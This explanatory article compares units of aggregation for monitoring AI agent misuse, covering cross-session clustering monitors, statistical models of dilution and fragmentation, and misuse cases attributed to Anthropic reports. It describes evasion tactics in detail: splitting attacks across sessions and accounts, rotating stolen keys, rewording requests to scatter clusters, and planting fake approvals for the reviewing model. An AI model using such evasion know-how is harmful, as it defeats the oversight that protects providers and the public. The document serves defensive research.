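# Choosing the unit of aggregation for agent oversight: sessions, accounts, organizations or model instances

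## What is a group-level monitor, and which groups can it use?

Companies that sell access to AI models run monitors, which are programs that read a model's inputs and actions and flag misuse. Most published designs read one conversation at a time. This is a weakness with AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, because a user can spread a harmful task over many conversations that each look harmless. A group-level monitor judges a set of actions together. Someone must first choose whether that set covers one conversation, one customer account, one company, or a wider collection of accounts that the same person seems to control. The group over which a monitor combines evidence before it decides is called its aggregation unit.

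A common reference point is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty targets, including technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Anthropic claims "high confidence" in the attribution in its shorter public summary, but neither document gives the evidence for it. The attackers' software split each intrusion into separate technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, and gave them to different copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and only the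 attackers' software combined the results across sessions.

Anthropic's account of how it noticed the misuse is less specific than later retellings. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that the company identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's report says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", and that investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Combining evidence probably mattered a good deal in those ten days, but the report doesn't say whether it led to the initial detection. At its peak the campaign sent several requests per second, which might stand out even without combining sessions.

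### From one transcript to many

A transcript-level monitor reads the latest request and everything else in the model's context, then returns a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious the request looks. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses the request or sends it for review. The monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

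Monitoring each transcript separately works well when one transcript contains the whole attack. Brown and colleagues report that their standard monitor, a small language model with a safety prompt, caught essentially all such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% of sessions. They then built attacks split across separate accounts, in which a supervising model described each piece of a hacking exercise to its workers as ordinary engineering. The same monitor caught about a fifth of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates.

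Splitting up a harmful request causes monitors some trouble even inside a single transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Its better monitors ranked a transcript with a split-up harmful request above a harmless one in about 95% of pairs. But every configuration was poor at raising its first alarm in the window that matters, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

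A group-level monitor keeps something from each transcript and combines it with what it kept from others. Brown and colleagues do this with suspicion scores:

1. A standard monitor scores the new request.
2. The system converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins a nearby cluster, whichever account it came from, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
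4. Each cluster stores its suspicious transcripts, minus duplicates, and the system sums the highest few scores.
5. If the sum passes a threshold, and enough single entries are suspicious in their own right, a second language model reads the collected transcripts side by side and allows or refuses the request. A high score on the new request alone can also trigger this reading.

Several moderate scores can together trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. This second reading takes a lot of compute but is rare, and about 99% of requests see almost no extra delay.

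*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a checklist instead of scores. Experts first list the components that each type of attack needs, which for phishing might include a page that captures passwords and code that sends email. A language model reads the answers from each session and ticks off the components they contain. The monitor combines the ticks under each user ID and flags the user once they cover a set fraction of any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated components add no ticks. The method can work even if no single session looks suspicious, but it assumes that the attacker stays under one user ID, as Isak and Dressman state.

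Grouping conversations does not guarantee that a monitor will catch a task split across them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who developed the clustering monitor, tested a monitor that reasoned over many independent conversations and found that such tasks could still often get past it.

The choice of unit also changes what recall and the false-alarm rate measure. Brown and colleagues measure recall as the share of campaigns caught, and they count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. Their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations with a wrongful refusal. In their harder test, with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate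 means about 400 with a wrongful refusal. Percentages counted by session, by user and by campaign are therefore not directly comparable.

### The candidate units

Some units are records that the provider keeps anyway. Others exist only as conclusions that it draws.

| Unit | What it is | What the provider observes | What the provider must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One continuous run or conversation with a model, sharing one context | Prompts, answers and tool calls, in order | The purpose behind them |
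| API key | A secret string that lets software use an account | Which key came with each request | Whether the holder is the owner |
| Account | The record under which a provider grants access and bills; it may hold several keys | Sign-up details, payments, network addresses, total use | How many people stand behind it, and who they are |
| End user | The person or program that a request ultimately serves | Often only the text of the request | Who that is, and whether they know where their request goes |
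| Organization | The customer entity registered above one or more accounts or keys | The registration and the accounts under it | Whether the entity is genuine, and who controls it |
| Linked accounts | Accounts that the provider judges to have one actor behind them | Traces that the accounts share | The common actor |
| Model instance | One running copy of a model, working in its own context | The transcript of each copy that it hosts | Which copies work on the same job |

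An actor is the person, group or company that directs a set of actions, however many accounts it uses. Overseers usually want to find the actor, but the table has no row for actors because no provider observes them directly.

Each unit has failed in at least one case. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its statements about who did what are the company's own claims.

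A session gives the provider its most detailed record, but that record can still lack the evidence of misuse. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude playing an invented person. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app. The studio deceived its customers through what it told them and how it charged them, and neither was visible in any conversation.

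Grouping by API key works badly when keys are stolen. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks with keys that other customers had left exposed, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The actor rotated among the keys, so each key's traffic contained only part of the campaign, mixed with the owner's legitimate use. If a monitor that groups by key did raise an alarm, it would identify the key's owner instead of the attacker.

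End users are not always responsible for what happens to their requests. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. The customers believed they were talking to Kimi. If this is accurate, Moonshot was responsible for the misuse, which was the bulk harvesting of exchanges. Grouping by end user would have split that activity into small, ordinary-looking pieces and attributed them to people who had no part in it.

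The word "organization" can mean a customer entry in the provider's records or the real company that directs the work, and the two don't always match. The dating-app studio was one actor, but Anthropic banned what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations" along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. A monitor that totals evidence by registered organization would have started from zero with each new registration. In a large, genuine company, by contrast, one employee's misuse may go unnoticed among the work of thousands of colleagues.

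For a person typing into a chat window, a session and a model instance are effectively the same unit, but the distinction matters once an agent starts other agents. Chinese-speaking operators whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007 had a lead agent divide up reconnaissance and pass the parts to many subagents running in parallel. The operators also saved target lists and stolen credentials between sessions so that new instances could continue the work of old ones. One instance is too small a unit for detecting this kind of operation. Judging all the instances together would help, but the provider can read the lead agent's transcript only if that agent runs on its service. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the supervisor was an open-weight model, which anyone can run on private hardware, and the monitor read only the workers' contexts.

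### Accounts and the people behind them

In a provider's records, most of these units nest, with sessions under keys, keys under accounts and accounts under organizations. Actors don't follow this hierarchy, so moving up a level is not always the right response when a monitor has too little evidence. Accounts are the clearest example.

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh (GTG-54006) used Claude to mass-produce fabricated political news, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 longer stories. The person rotated through 29 accounts, so each account held only a fraction of the output. In another of Anthropic's cases, an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus, turned out to be a relay, an intermediary that resells model access. More than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through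 it within days, and one of them spent about an hour on the grant application.

Monitoring accounts instead of sessions would have helped in the Bangladeshi case, but not enough, because the actor used several accounts. In the relay case, it would have mixed one researcher's hour of work with the activity of a dozen strangers on the same account. No level of the billing hierarchy fits both cases. When one person directs dozens of instances from a single account, even the number of participants can only be guessed.

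### Linking, and two ways to get it wrong

Linked accounts are the only unit in the table meant to follow the actor. Linking, which computer scientists also call entity resolution, means deciding from evidence that several accounts belong to one actor. Isak and Dressman suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and network addresses as traces that are harder to spread over many accounts than a user ID. These traces can show that accounts have something in common, but not always that they share an owner.

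A false merge groups accounts that belong to different actors. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba extracted Claude's reasoning through two main pools of fraudulent accounts, the first containing nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers of AI models, because different companies often use the same proxy networks. An analyst who treated the shared pool as a single actor would have attributed DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests to Alibaba.

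A monitor that misses a link will treat accounts of the same actor as unrelated. Anthropic traced one influence operation (GTG-84006) to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. The people involved shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but the same agent platform and operating playbook recurred across their workspaces. A monitor that compared only payment cards and addresses would have missed the connection. Even after linking them, Anthropic could not verify how far anyone directed the work centrally, so this may have been one actor or several with a common cause.

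A false merge can cause dilution, where harmful actions are harder to detect because they are pooled with many harmless ones. A missed link causes fragmentation, where one actor's harmful actions are spread across several groups and no group contains enough of them to raise an alarm. Dilution can also occur without a linking error, since one actor may do a lot of harmless work on a correctly identified account.

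The harm from a false merge depends on how the monitor combines evidence. If it averages suspicion over the group, harmless traffic lowers the score and the monitor misses the attack. Harmless traffic doesn't untick items on a checklist like Magnet's, but wrongly merged accounts can fill the checklist by accident. For example, if one stranger builds a login page, another writes code to send newsletters, and a third drafts a password-reset email, the group appears to have most of a phishing kit.

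## Why do large groups hide misuse while small groups miss it?

Larger groups reduce fragmentation by bringing more of one actor's actions together, but they increase dilution by including more of other people's actions. A short statistical model shows how large the two effects are.

Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Harmless actions score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful actions vary just as much but score d higher on average. If d is 1, the misuse is fairly well disguised, because about one harmless action in six scores higher than the average harmful one. Assume for now that the scores are independent, so a high score on one action doesn't make a high score on the next more likely.

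The monitor then adds up the scores in a group of n actions, of which k are harmful:

1. Each harmful action adds d to the expected sum and harmless actions add nothing, so the expected sum is k × d.
2. Every action adds random variation, whether it is harmful or not. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n.
3. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation puts groups of all sizes on one scale. The expected standardized score is k × d / √n.

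If a group contains only harmful actions, k equals n and the score is d × √n. Fragmentation lowers this score by reducing n. If an actor spreads the actions evenly over 20 accounts, each account's score is the score of a single account holding them all divided by √20, or about 4.5. Dilution lowers the score because strangers' actions raise n without changing k. This effect is fairly gradual, since a group must grow to four times its size before its score halves.

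A larger group helps only if enough of the extra actions are harmful. If a constant share p of all actions is harmful, the score is p × d × √n, which rises with the group size n. If the number of harmful actions is fixed, the score falls as the group grows.

In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) found both patterns when detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a secret trigger. Their detector scores each query, and an operator can average the scores over a window of queries from one user, session, customer or API key. With repeated triggering, single triggered queries scored higher than clean ones in 93% to 97% of pairs, and averages over five queries did so every time. When only one query in 20 carried the trigger, the detector needed windows of about 100 queries to work well. At one in 100, even windows of 200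 were weak. But a single triggered query could disappear in a window of 100 or 200, even though the detector caught it when scoring queries individually. Wen and colleagues conclude that choosing a window size means assuming something about how the attacker behaves, and the same is true of choosing an aggregation unit.

### Why more groups mean a higher threshold

The right alarm threshold for a group's standardized score depends on how many groups the monitor tests. By chance alone, a harmless group scores above 3.09 about once in 1,000 tests, above 4.26 once in 100,000, and above 5.20 once in 10 million. A provider that tests 10 million accounts a day with a threshold of 4.26 should expect about 100 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 5.20 would reduce that to about one a day.

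There are more small units than large ones, so small units need higher thresholds. The increase is modest, since testing a hundred times as many groups raises the threshold by less than one point here.

The penalty is much larger if the monitor also has to search for the groups. In *On combinatorial testing problems*, Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010) study a tester who sees a long list of scores and must decide whether some subset has a raised average, knowing only which subsets are possible. One natural test adds up the scores in each candidate subset and takes the highest total. That total has to exceed the highest total that chance would produce, which tends to rise with the number of candidates.

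The effect can be severe in account monitoring. Suppose a monitor pools the 20 accounts with the highest standardized scores out of 100,000 harmless ones. Those 20 would average about 3.8, and the pooled group would score about 17, far above any of the thresholds just mentioned. A monitor that picks a group for its high scores can't use a threshold meant for groups chosen in advance. It needs either other grounds for linking the accounts, such as shared payment details, or a higher threshold that allows for the search.

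### Sixty harmful actions

The numbers in this example are invented. One actor takes 60 harmful actions with d = 1, three on each of 20 accounts, and no other actions. The monitor's threshold of 4.26 gives one false alarm per 100,000 harmless groups.

| Group | Actions (n) | Harmful (k) | Expected score | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.6% |
| Seven linked accounts | 21 | 21 | 4.58 | 63% |
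| All 20 linked accounts | 60 | 60 | 7.75 | over 99.9% |
| All 20, plus 138 harmless actions | 198 | 60 | 4.26 | 50% |
| An organization that contains all 20 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.01% |

The last column follows from the one before it. A group's actual score varies around its expected score with a standard deviation of 1, so a group whose expected score equals the threshold exceeds it about half the time. A 90% chance of detection requires an expected score of about 5.5, which takes 11 linked accounts instead of seven.

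If the provider tests the accounts separately, each has a 0.6% chance of setting off an alarm, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 11%. An alarm on one account would reveal only three of the 60 actions. The same 60 actions are hard to detect at the level of the organization, because they add 60 to a sum of 10,000 scores, and random variation gives that sum a standard deviation of 100.

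Between these extremes, a provider could miss 13 of the 20 accounts, or wrongly merge 46 innocent accounts of three actions each (138 actions in total), and still have about an even chance of detecting the misuse. With the stricter threshold of 5.20, an even chance requires linking about nine of the accounts, and the full group can include only 73 harmless actions.

The formula also gives a rule for doubtful accounts. Adding a small account raises the expected score if the harmful share of its actions is more than half the harmful share in the group so far. When everything in the group is harmful, as here, linking a small account raises the expected score if the account is more likely than not to belong to the actor. This rule covers only detection, not the effect of an alarm on a customer whom the provider linked by mistake.

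Epidemiologists have measured a similar loss in disease surveillance. In *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007) scattered 90 simulated cases at random over a circular region and placed ten more in a small square to represent a local outbreak. They then replaced each exact location with the nearest point on a grid, much as health agencies do when they release only a postcode. A standard test found nearly every outbreak with exact locations, but only roughly 40% on the coarsest grid. False detections rose from about 2% with exact locations to nearly 20% or more with any grid. A grid can cause both kinds of error because a coarse cell adds unrelated cases to the outbreak and a boundary may split the outbreak in two. The comparison is loose, though, because a detection counted only if it was close to the true location, so some of the loss reflects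 imprecision about where the outbreak was. Jones and Kulldorff (2012), in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, also warn that grouping cases by postcode or county can mask small areas of high risk.

### When customers differ

So far every harmless customer has had the same average score of 0, but real customers' averages differ. A company that tests its clients' network security will look more suspicious than a bakery every day, for innocent reasons. Wen and colleagues saw such differences even between ordinary tasks. Their detector uses the rate at which a large model accepts the words that a small model proposes, and the average rate ranged from about 0.68 for clean summarization requests to 0.83 for clean maths problems.

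Let the customers' own averages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of τ. A customer whose average is 0.1 too high adds 0.1 to the sum with every action, so the error grows in proportion to n and its variance in proportion to n². The expected score becomes

k × d / √(n + n²τ²).

The new term has less effect on the scores of small groups. With τ = 0.1, the score in the example falls from 1.73 to 1.71 for a single account and from 7.75 to 6.12 for the 20 linked accounts, but from 0.6 to 0.06 for the organization. The term also limits how much more data can help, because the score of a group with a constant harmful share p levels off at p × d / τ as the group grows. With d = 1 and τ = 0.1, about 43% of an organization's actions would have to be harmful before its expected score could reach 4.26, however long the monitor ran.

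A monitor that ignores these differences instead flags too many harmless groups. Under the same assumptions, a threshold meant to flag one harmless group in 100,000 would flag about a third of harmless organizations with 10,000 actions. The n² term applies in full only if all the actions in a group depart from the average by the same amount and in the same direction, as they might in a security company. Among unrelated customers, the departures partly cancel.

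Statisticians who compare hospitals call this problem overdispersion. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, warned that ignoring it could lead a regulator to class many institutions as abnormal. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the usual correction, which adds a fixed variance between hospitals to the chance variation within each one. The chance variation in a hospital's death rate shrinks as it treats more patients, but the added variance stays the same. In audit data on heart procedures in England and Wales, an uncorrected model flagged several more hospitals than the corrected methods did.

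The correction reduces false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive to large groups. A better remedy is to reduce τ by comparing each customer with similar customers. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017) do this for credit cards in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*. They match each account with others that have behaved similarly, then flag the account if its behaviour later differs strongly from theirs. A provider could likewise compare security companies with one another. This would probably work less well for new accounts, which have no past behaviour to match.

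### Sum, maximum and the highest k scores

A monitor can judge a group without adding up every score. Most of the harmless scores in a large group carry no information about the attack, so the monitor might do better to ignore them.

The simplest alternative is the maximum, the highest single score in the group, which resists dilution well. If one of an organization's 10,000 actions is a blatant attack with d = 8, the expected standardized sum is only 0.08. For the maximum, a false-alarm rate of one group in 100,000 requires a threshold of about 6.0, which the attack has a 98% chance of passing. The threshold for a group of 60 actions would be about 5.1, so making the group 167 times larger raises it by less than one point.

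Scoring a group by its highest-scoring action does badly when no single action stands out, because several moderate scores count for no more than the highest of them. In the original example, with 60 harmful actions and d = 1, the chance that any of them scores above 6.0 is about 1 in 60,000.

A top-k statistic, the sum of the k highest scores, lies between the two. With k = 1 it is the maximum and with k = n it is the full sum. Take 60 harmful actions among 10,000 again, but let d be 3:

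- The expected standardized sum is 1.8, which gives less than a 1% chance of an alarm.
- The maximum catches the attack about 8% of the time.
- The 60 highest scores add up to about 170 in a harmless organization, give or take 3 or 4. With the attack present they add up to about 206, so detection is almost certain.

Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor relies on such a sum, which probably helps it cope with clusters full of ordinary traffic. Even so, its advantage over a standard monitor shrank as they added more harmless conversations.

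Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind faced the same choice within single prompts. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tests probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state at each token (a word or part of a word). A probe must combine up to a million of these readings into one judgement on whether the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. For the hardest cases, the researchers placed harmful requests among very long stretches of code. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of these requests, compared with 13.69% of those in short prompts. The same type of probe missed only 1.73% of the requests in long prompts when it took the highest value of a running average instead, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with about 1% of short ones. The researchers had set the thresholds on short prompts,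 and in a long prompt the running average has many more chances to exceed them.

The probe they selected for further tests takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, a method that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. Some of that improvement probably comes from other changes to the probe. The unit here is a token in one prompt, so the percentages don't carry over to accounts, but the trade-off between averages and maxima is the same.

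Choosing k requires a guess about how many actions are harmful. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a statistic that avoids the guess. It counts the scores above each of many cutoffs, compares each count with what chance would produce, and keeps the most surprising excess. In very large samples, it works wherever the best possible test does. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest d that any test can detect when nobody knows which actions belong together. For 60 harmful actions among 10,000, this is about 1.01. A monitor that used only the highest score would need a d of about 1.43. The formula describes very large samples, so it is a rough guide for 10,000 actions, but it suggests that the example's d of 1 is about the smallest any statistic could detect.

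Knowing how the raised scores are arranged lowers that limit. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) covers the case where they lie next to each other in a sequence, so the tester has to check only unbroken runs. For 60 raised scores among 10,000, its formula gives a detectable d of about 0.55. A grouping that kept an actor's actions together would also help, because it would leave far fewer combinations to test.

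None of these statistics fixes fragmentation, because discarding a group's harmless scores does not recover harmful scores filed under another group. Each account in the example has only three scores, so the top-3 sum is the same as the ordinary sum and the expected standardized score is still 1.73. The maximum does worse, with less than a 0.1% chance of an alarm on each account.

### The actor as the ideal group

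A group containing all the harmful actions and nothing else would have the highest expected score, but picking out that group requires already knowing which actions are harmful. Among groups that can be defined without that knowledge, the actor is the best in this model because it includes all of one campaign's harmful actions and leaves out other people's actions.

Even when actions are grouped by actor, the actor's harmless work dilutes the group, and misuse can be too well disguised for any grouping to reveal. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that for a set of 60 actions, the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test total at least one half if d is below about 0.14, even if the tester knows exactly which 60 actions to add up.

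The larger difficulty is that the monitor sees only identifiers such as accounts, not the actor behind them, and an attacker can rotate identifiers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that each new account takes effort and may need a different payment or verification method, and it suggests that providers make throwaway identities harder to obtain. In the example, an actor who could obtain only three accounts would have to put 20 harmful actions on each. Each account would then have an expected score of 4.47, and the chance that at least one set off an alarm would be about 93%, even if the monitor did not link the accounts.

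## How much does watching across sessions and accounts improve detection?

A provider can see what a request asks for but not which actor is behind it. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 therefore aggregates similar requests, whoever sent them, and needs no evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. In simulated traffic, it caught moderately more split-up attacks than a standard monitor. In the harder of two tests, it caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 at the same false-alarm rate.

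### Clusters of similar requests

The method assumes that the pieces of a harmful task still have something in common after an attacker rewords them, because they all serve the same goal. If so, their embeddings should lie close together, and the cluster they form can serve as a proxy for the actor.

Clusters are an imperfect stand-in for actors. Strangers who ask about the same software may end up in one cluster, much like a false merge, and an actor who works on both malware and phishing emails will probably end up in two, much like a missed link. An alarm therefore points to a set of related requests rather than a person. This fits the monitor's response, which is to refuse the latest request rather than ban an account.

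The monitor has to do the grouping while the user waits for an answer. Comparing each new request with every stored transcript would take time proportional to the number of transcripts, and regrouping all of them would take time proportional to the square of that number. Brown and colleagues compare each request only with the centre of each cluster, which takes much less time. If a million transcripts fell into 10,000 clusters, for example, the monitor would make 10,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. The monitor also merges two clusters when the same requests keep matching both.

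Few cases go to the second language model. Its prompt contains instructions to give more weight to matching evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and to treat the suspicion scores as hints. It also contains a warning that the policy may block legitimate defensive security work.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on split-up attacks whose goal was to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The test policy treated the exercises as misuse, although the researchers don't claim that providers should refuse them.

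The researchers inserted the attack conversations at random points in a stream of harmless ones taken from recordings of coding agents and web tasks. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless samples. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same safety prompt, so the difference between them should come from the clustering and the second reading.

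| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-alarm rate | Wrongful refusals per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |
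| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |

The last two rows show the largest advantage. To catch 85% of campaigns in the heavier traffic, the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations.

The clustering monitor also detected campaigns earlier. At the setting where it caught 85.0% of campaigns, the 99th percentile of the delay before detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. Part of that difference reflects fewer missed campaigns rather than faster detection, because a missed campaign counts at its full length.

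The false alarms are a serious problem for any large service. Even the lowest rate in the table means 14,700 wrongful refusals per million harmless conversations, and misuse in real traffic is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. If misuse occurred in one conversation in 100,000, a million conversations would contain ten harmful ones, and nearly everyone the monitor refused would be innocent. The standard monitor has the same problem.

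The table shows that detection gets harder as the share of harmless traffic grows. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false-alarm rate of no more than 3.09%, while with a hundred times as much it needed a rate of 4.30% to catch 85.0%. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage shrinks in heavier traffic, but the table doesn't show this clearly because the two traffic levels use different false-alarm rates. The largest test stream had tens of thousands of conversations, and it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain among the millions that a large provider handles.

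The test may also have been easier than real monitoring in two ways. First, the harmless recordings were mostly of software repair, customer service and web navigation. A provider whose customers include security firms would have many innocent conversations that resemble the attack, so it would probably see more false alarms. Second, the attack pieces came from one supervising program working on self-contained puzzles. A real campaign can last for weeks and involve very different kinds of work, so its pieces may have less in common.

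Catching a campaign also matters less if the attacker could succeed without the monitored service. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2 workers. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% with the same workers. Refusing the workers' requests would have hindered an attacker with GLM-5 very little on these exercises.

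### Two months of attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor groups requests can try to interfere with the grouping. Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of their monitor over two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, which a real attacker normally can't see.

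The researchers found that superficial wording changes could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters and delay the second reading. This is the same fragmentation problem, but across clusters instead of accounts. They responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

The red-teamers also found that ambiguous transcripts stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, sorts the rest by suspicion and passes only the highest-scoring entries to the second model. Brown and colleagues don't report how much either repair improved recall or reduced false alarms, so the exercise gives stronger evidence that the weaknesses exist than that the repairs work.

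To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safety training should prevent. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many variants and reuse material even after switching to a new user ID. The cluster collects these variants, so the second model receives a series of attempts where a standard monitor would receive only the latest.

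For both jailbreaks and split-up attacks, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. This is good evidence that the extra detection came from combining sessions and not just from reading more text. But the red-teamers worked partly in isolated copies of the system, where the clusters probably held little harmless traffic. An attacker who arrives with a finished jailbreak would also leave fewer variants to find.

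Some attempts targeted the second model by planting false approvals or fake monitor results in the text it would read. The monitor still caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%) but missed the other 116. Any monitor that reads stored transcripts is exposed to whatever attackers have written in them.

### Remembering one user's most suspicious requests

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested a simpler unit, the individual user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, a revision of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. A weak model that split each question into harmless-looking parts and put those to GPT-5 could answer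 50.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, since each question had four options.

The parts were hard to recognize one at a time. Llama Guard 3, a small model built to classify unsafe text, rated a part of a refused question as more unsafe than a part of a permitted one in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the figure to 76%.

The researchers then assumed that the provider could trace every query to one user, and looked for a way to use that history. A rolling window, which shows the classifier the user's latest queries, worked when a large share of the queries were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by adding enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out. Their alternative was a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries, however old they are. Whenever a new query arrives, a model reads the buffer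 and decides whether to block the user.

The buffer raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 71% to 86% with Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 76% to 79% with the much smaller Llama Guard. Keeping the evidence seems to help mainly if the model that reads it is capable enough to connect the pieces.

Most of the alarms were still wrong. Brown and colleagues set the thresholds in the 2025 benchmark to catch 90% of the harmful cases and measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

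| Harmful share of an attacker's queries | Precision, each query alone | Precision, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

When one query in 100 was harmful, judging queries one at a time did barely better than flagging them at random, which would be right 1% of the time. The buffer's precision fell much less as the attacker added harmless queries, but more than four in five of its alarms were false in every row. The paper labels 100% minus the precision a false-positive rate, but this is the share of alarms that are wrong, not the share of harmless users who set off an alarm.

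These precision figures would not carry over to a real service. The harmless queries in the test came from other exam questions on hazardous biology, so they resembled the attack more than most customers' queries would. But attackers would also be much rarer than in the test. The design also loses track of anyone who switches to a new account, which was the main reason for the later move to clusters.

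### When more history makes detection worse

A provider could look for relevant evidence in earlier sessions by giving a model all of them to read. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this method with two alternatives and found that it did worse than expected.

The benchmark has 54 invented scenarios. In each one, an agent has a written role, such as a customer-support assistant that must never share passwords. Twenty-six scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions. Fourteen contain only routine work, and the other 14 contain harmless work with a suspicious pattern, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. The attack scenarios are short, with 22 to 40 messages each, and about four of those messages belong to the attack.

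Azarafrooz also made a harder version by having a language model reword the sessions that gave the attacks away. The model had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file names. The rewording left 12 attacks in which a monitor reading one session at a time found nothing wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the scenarios from each of three inputs: each session alone, the full history in order, and a buffer of at most 50 messages that a filter had picked out as unusual. The filter turns each message into an embedding and measures how far it lies from examples of permitted work for that role. It keeps the message if the distance exceeds that of about 90% of the examples. If the buffer overflows, the system merges two similar entries, and the model then reads only the text of the more suspicious one.

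| What the model read | Attacks caught, original version (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded version (of 26) | False alarms, routine work (of 14) | False alarms, suspicious pattern (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Filtered messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

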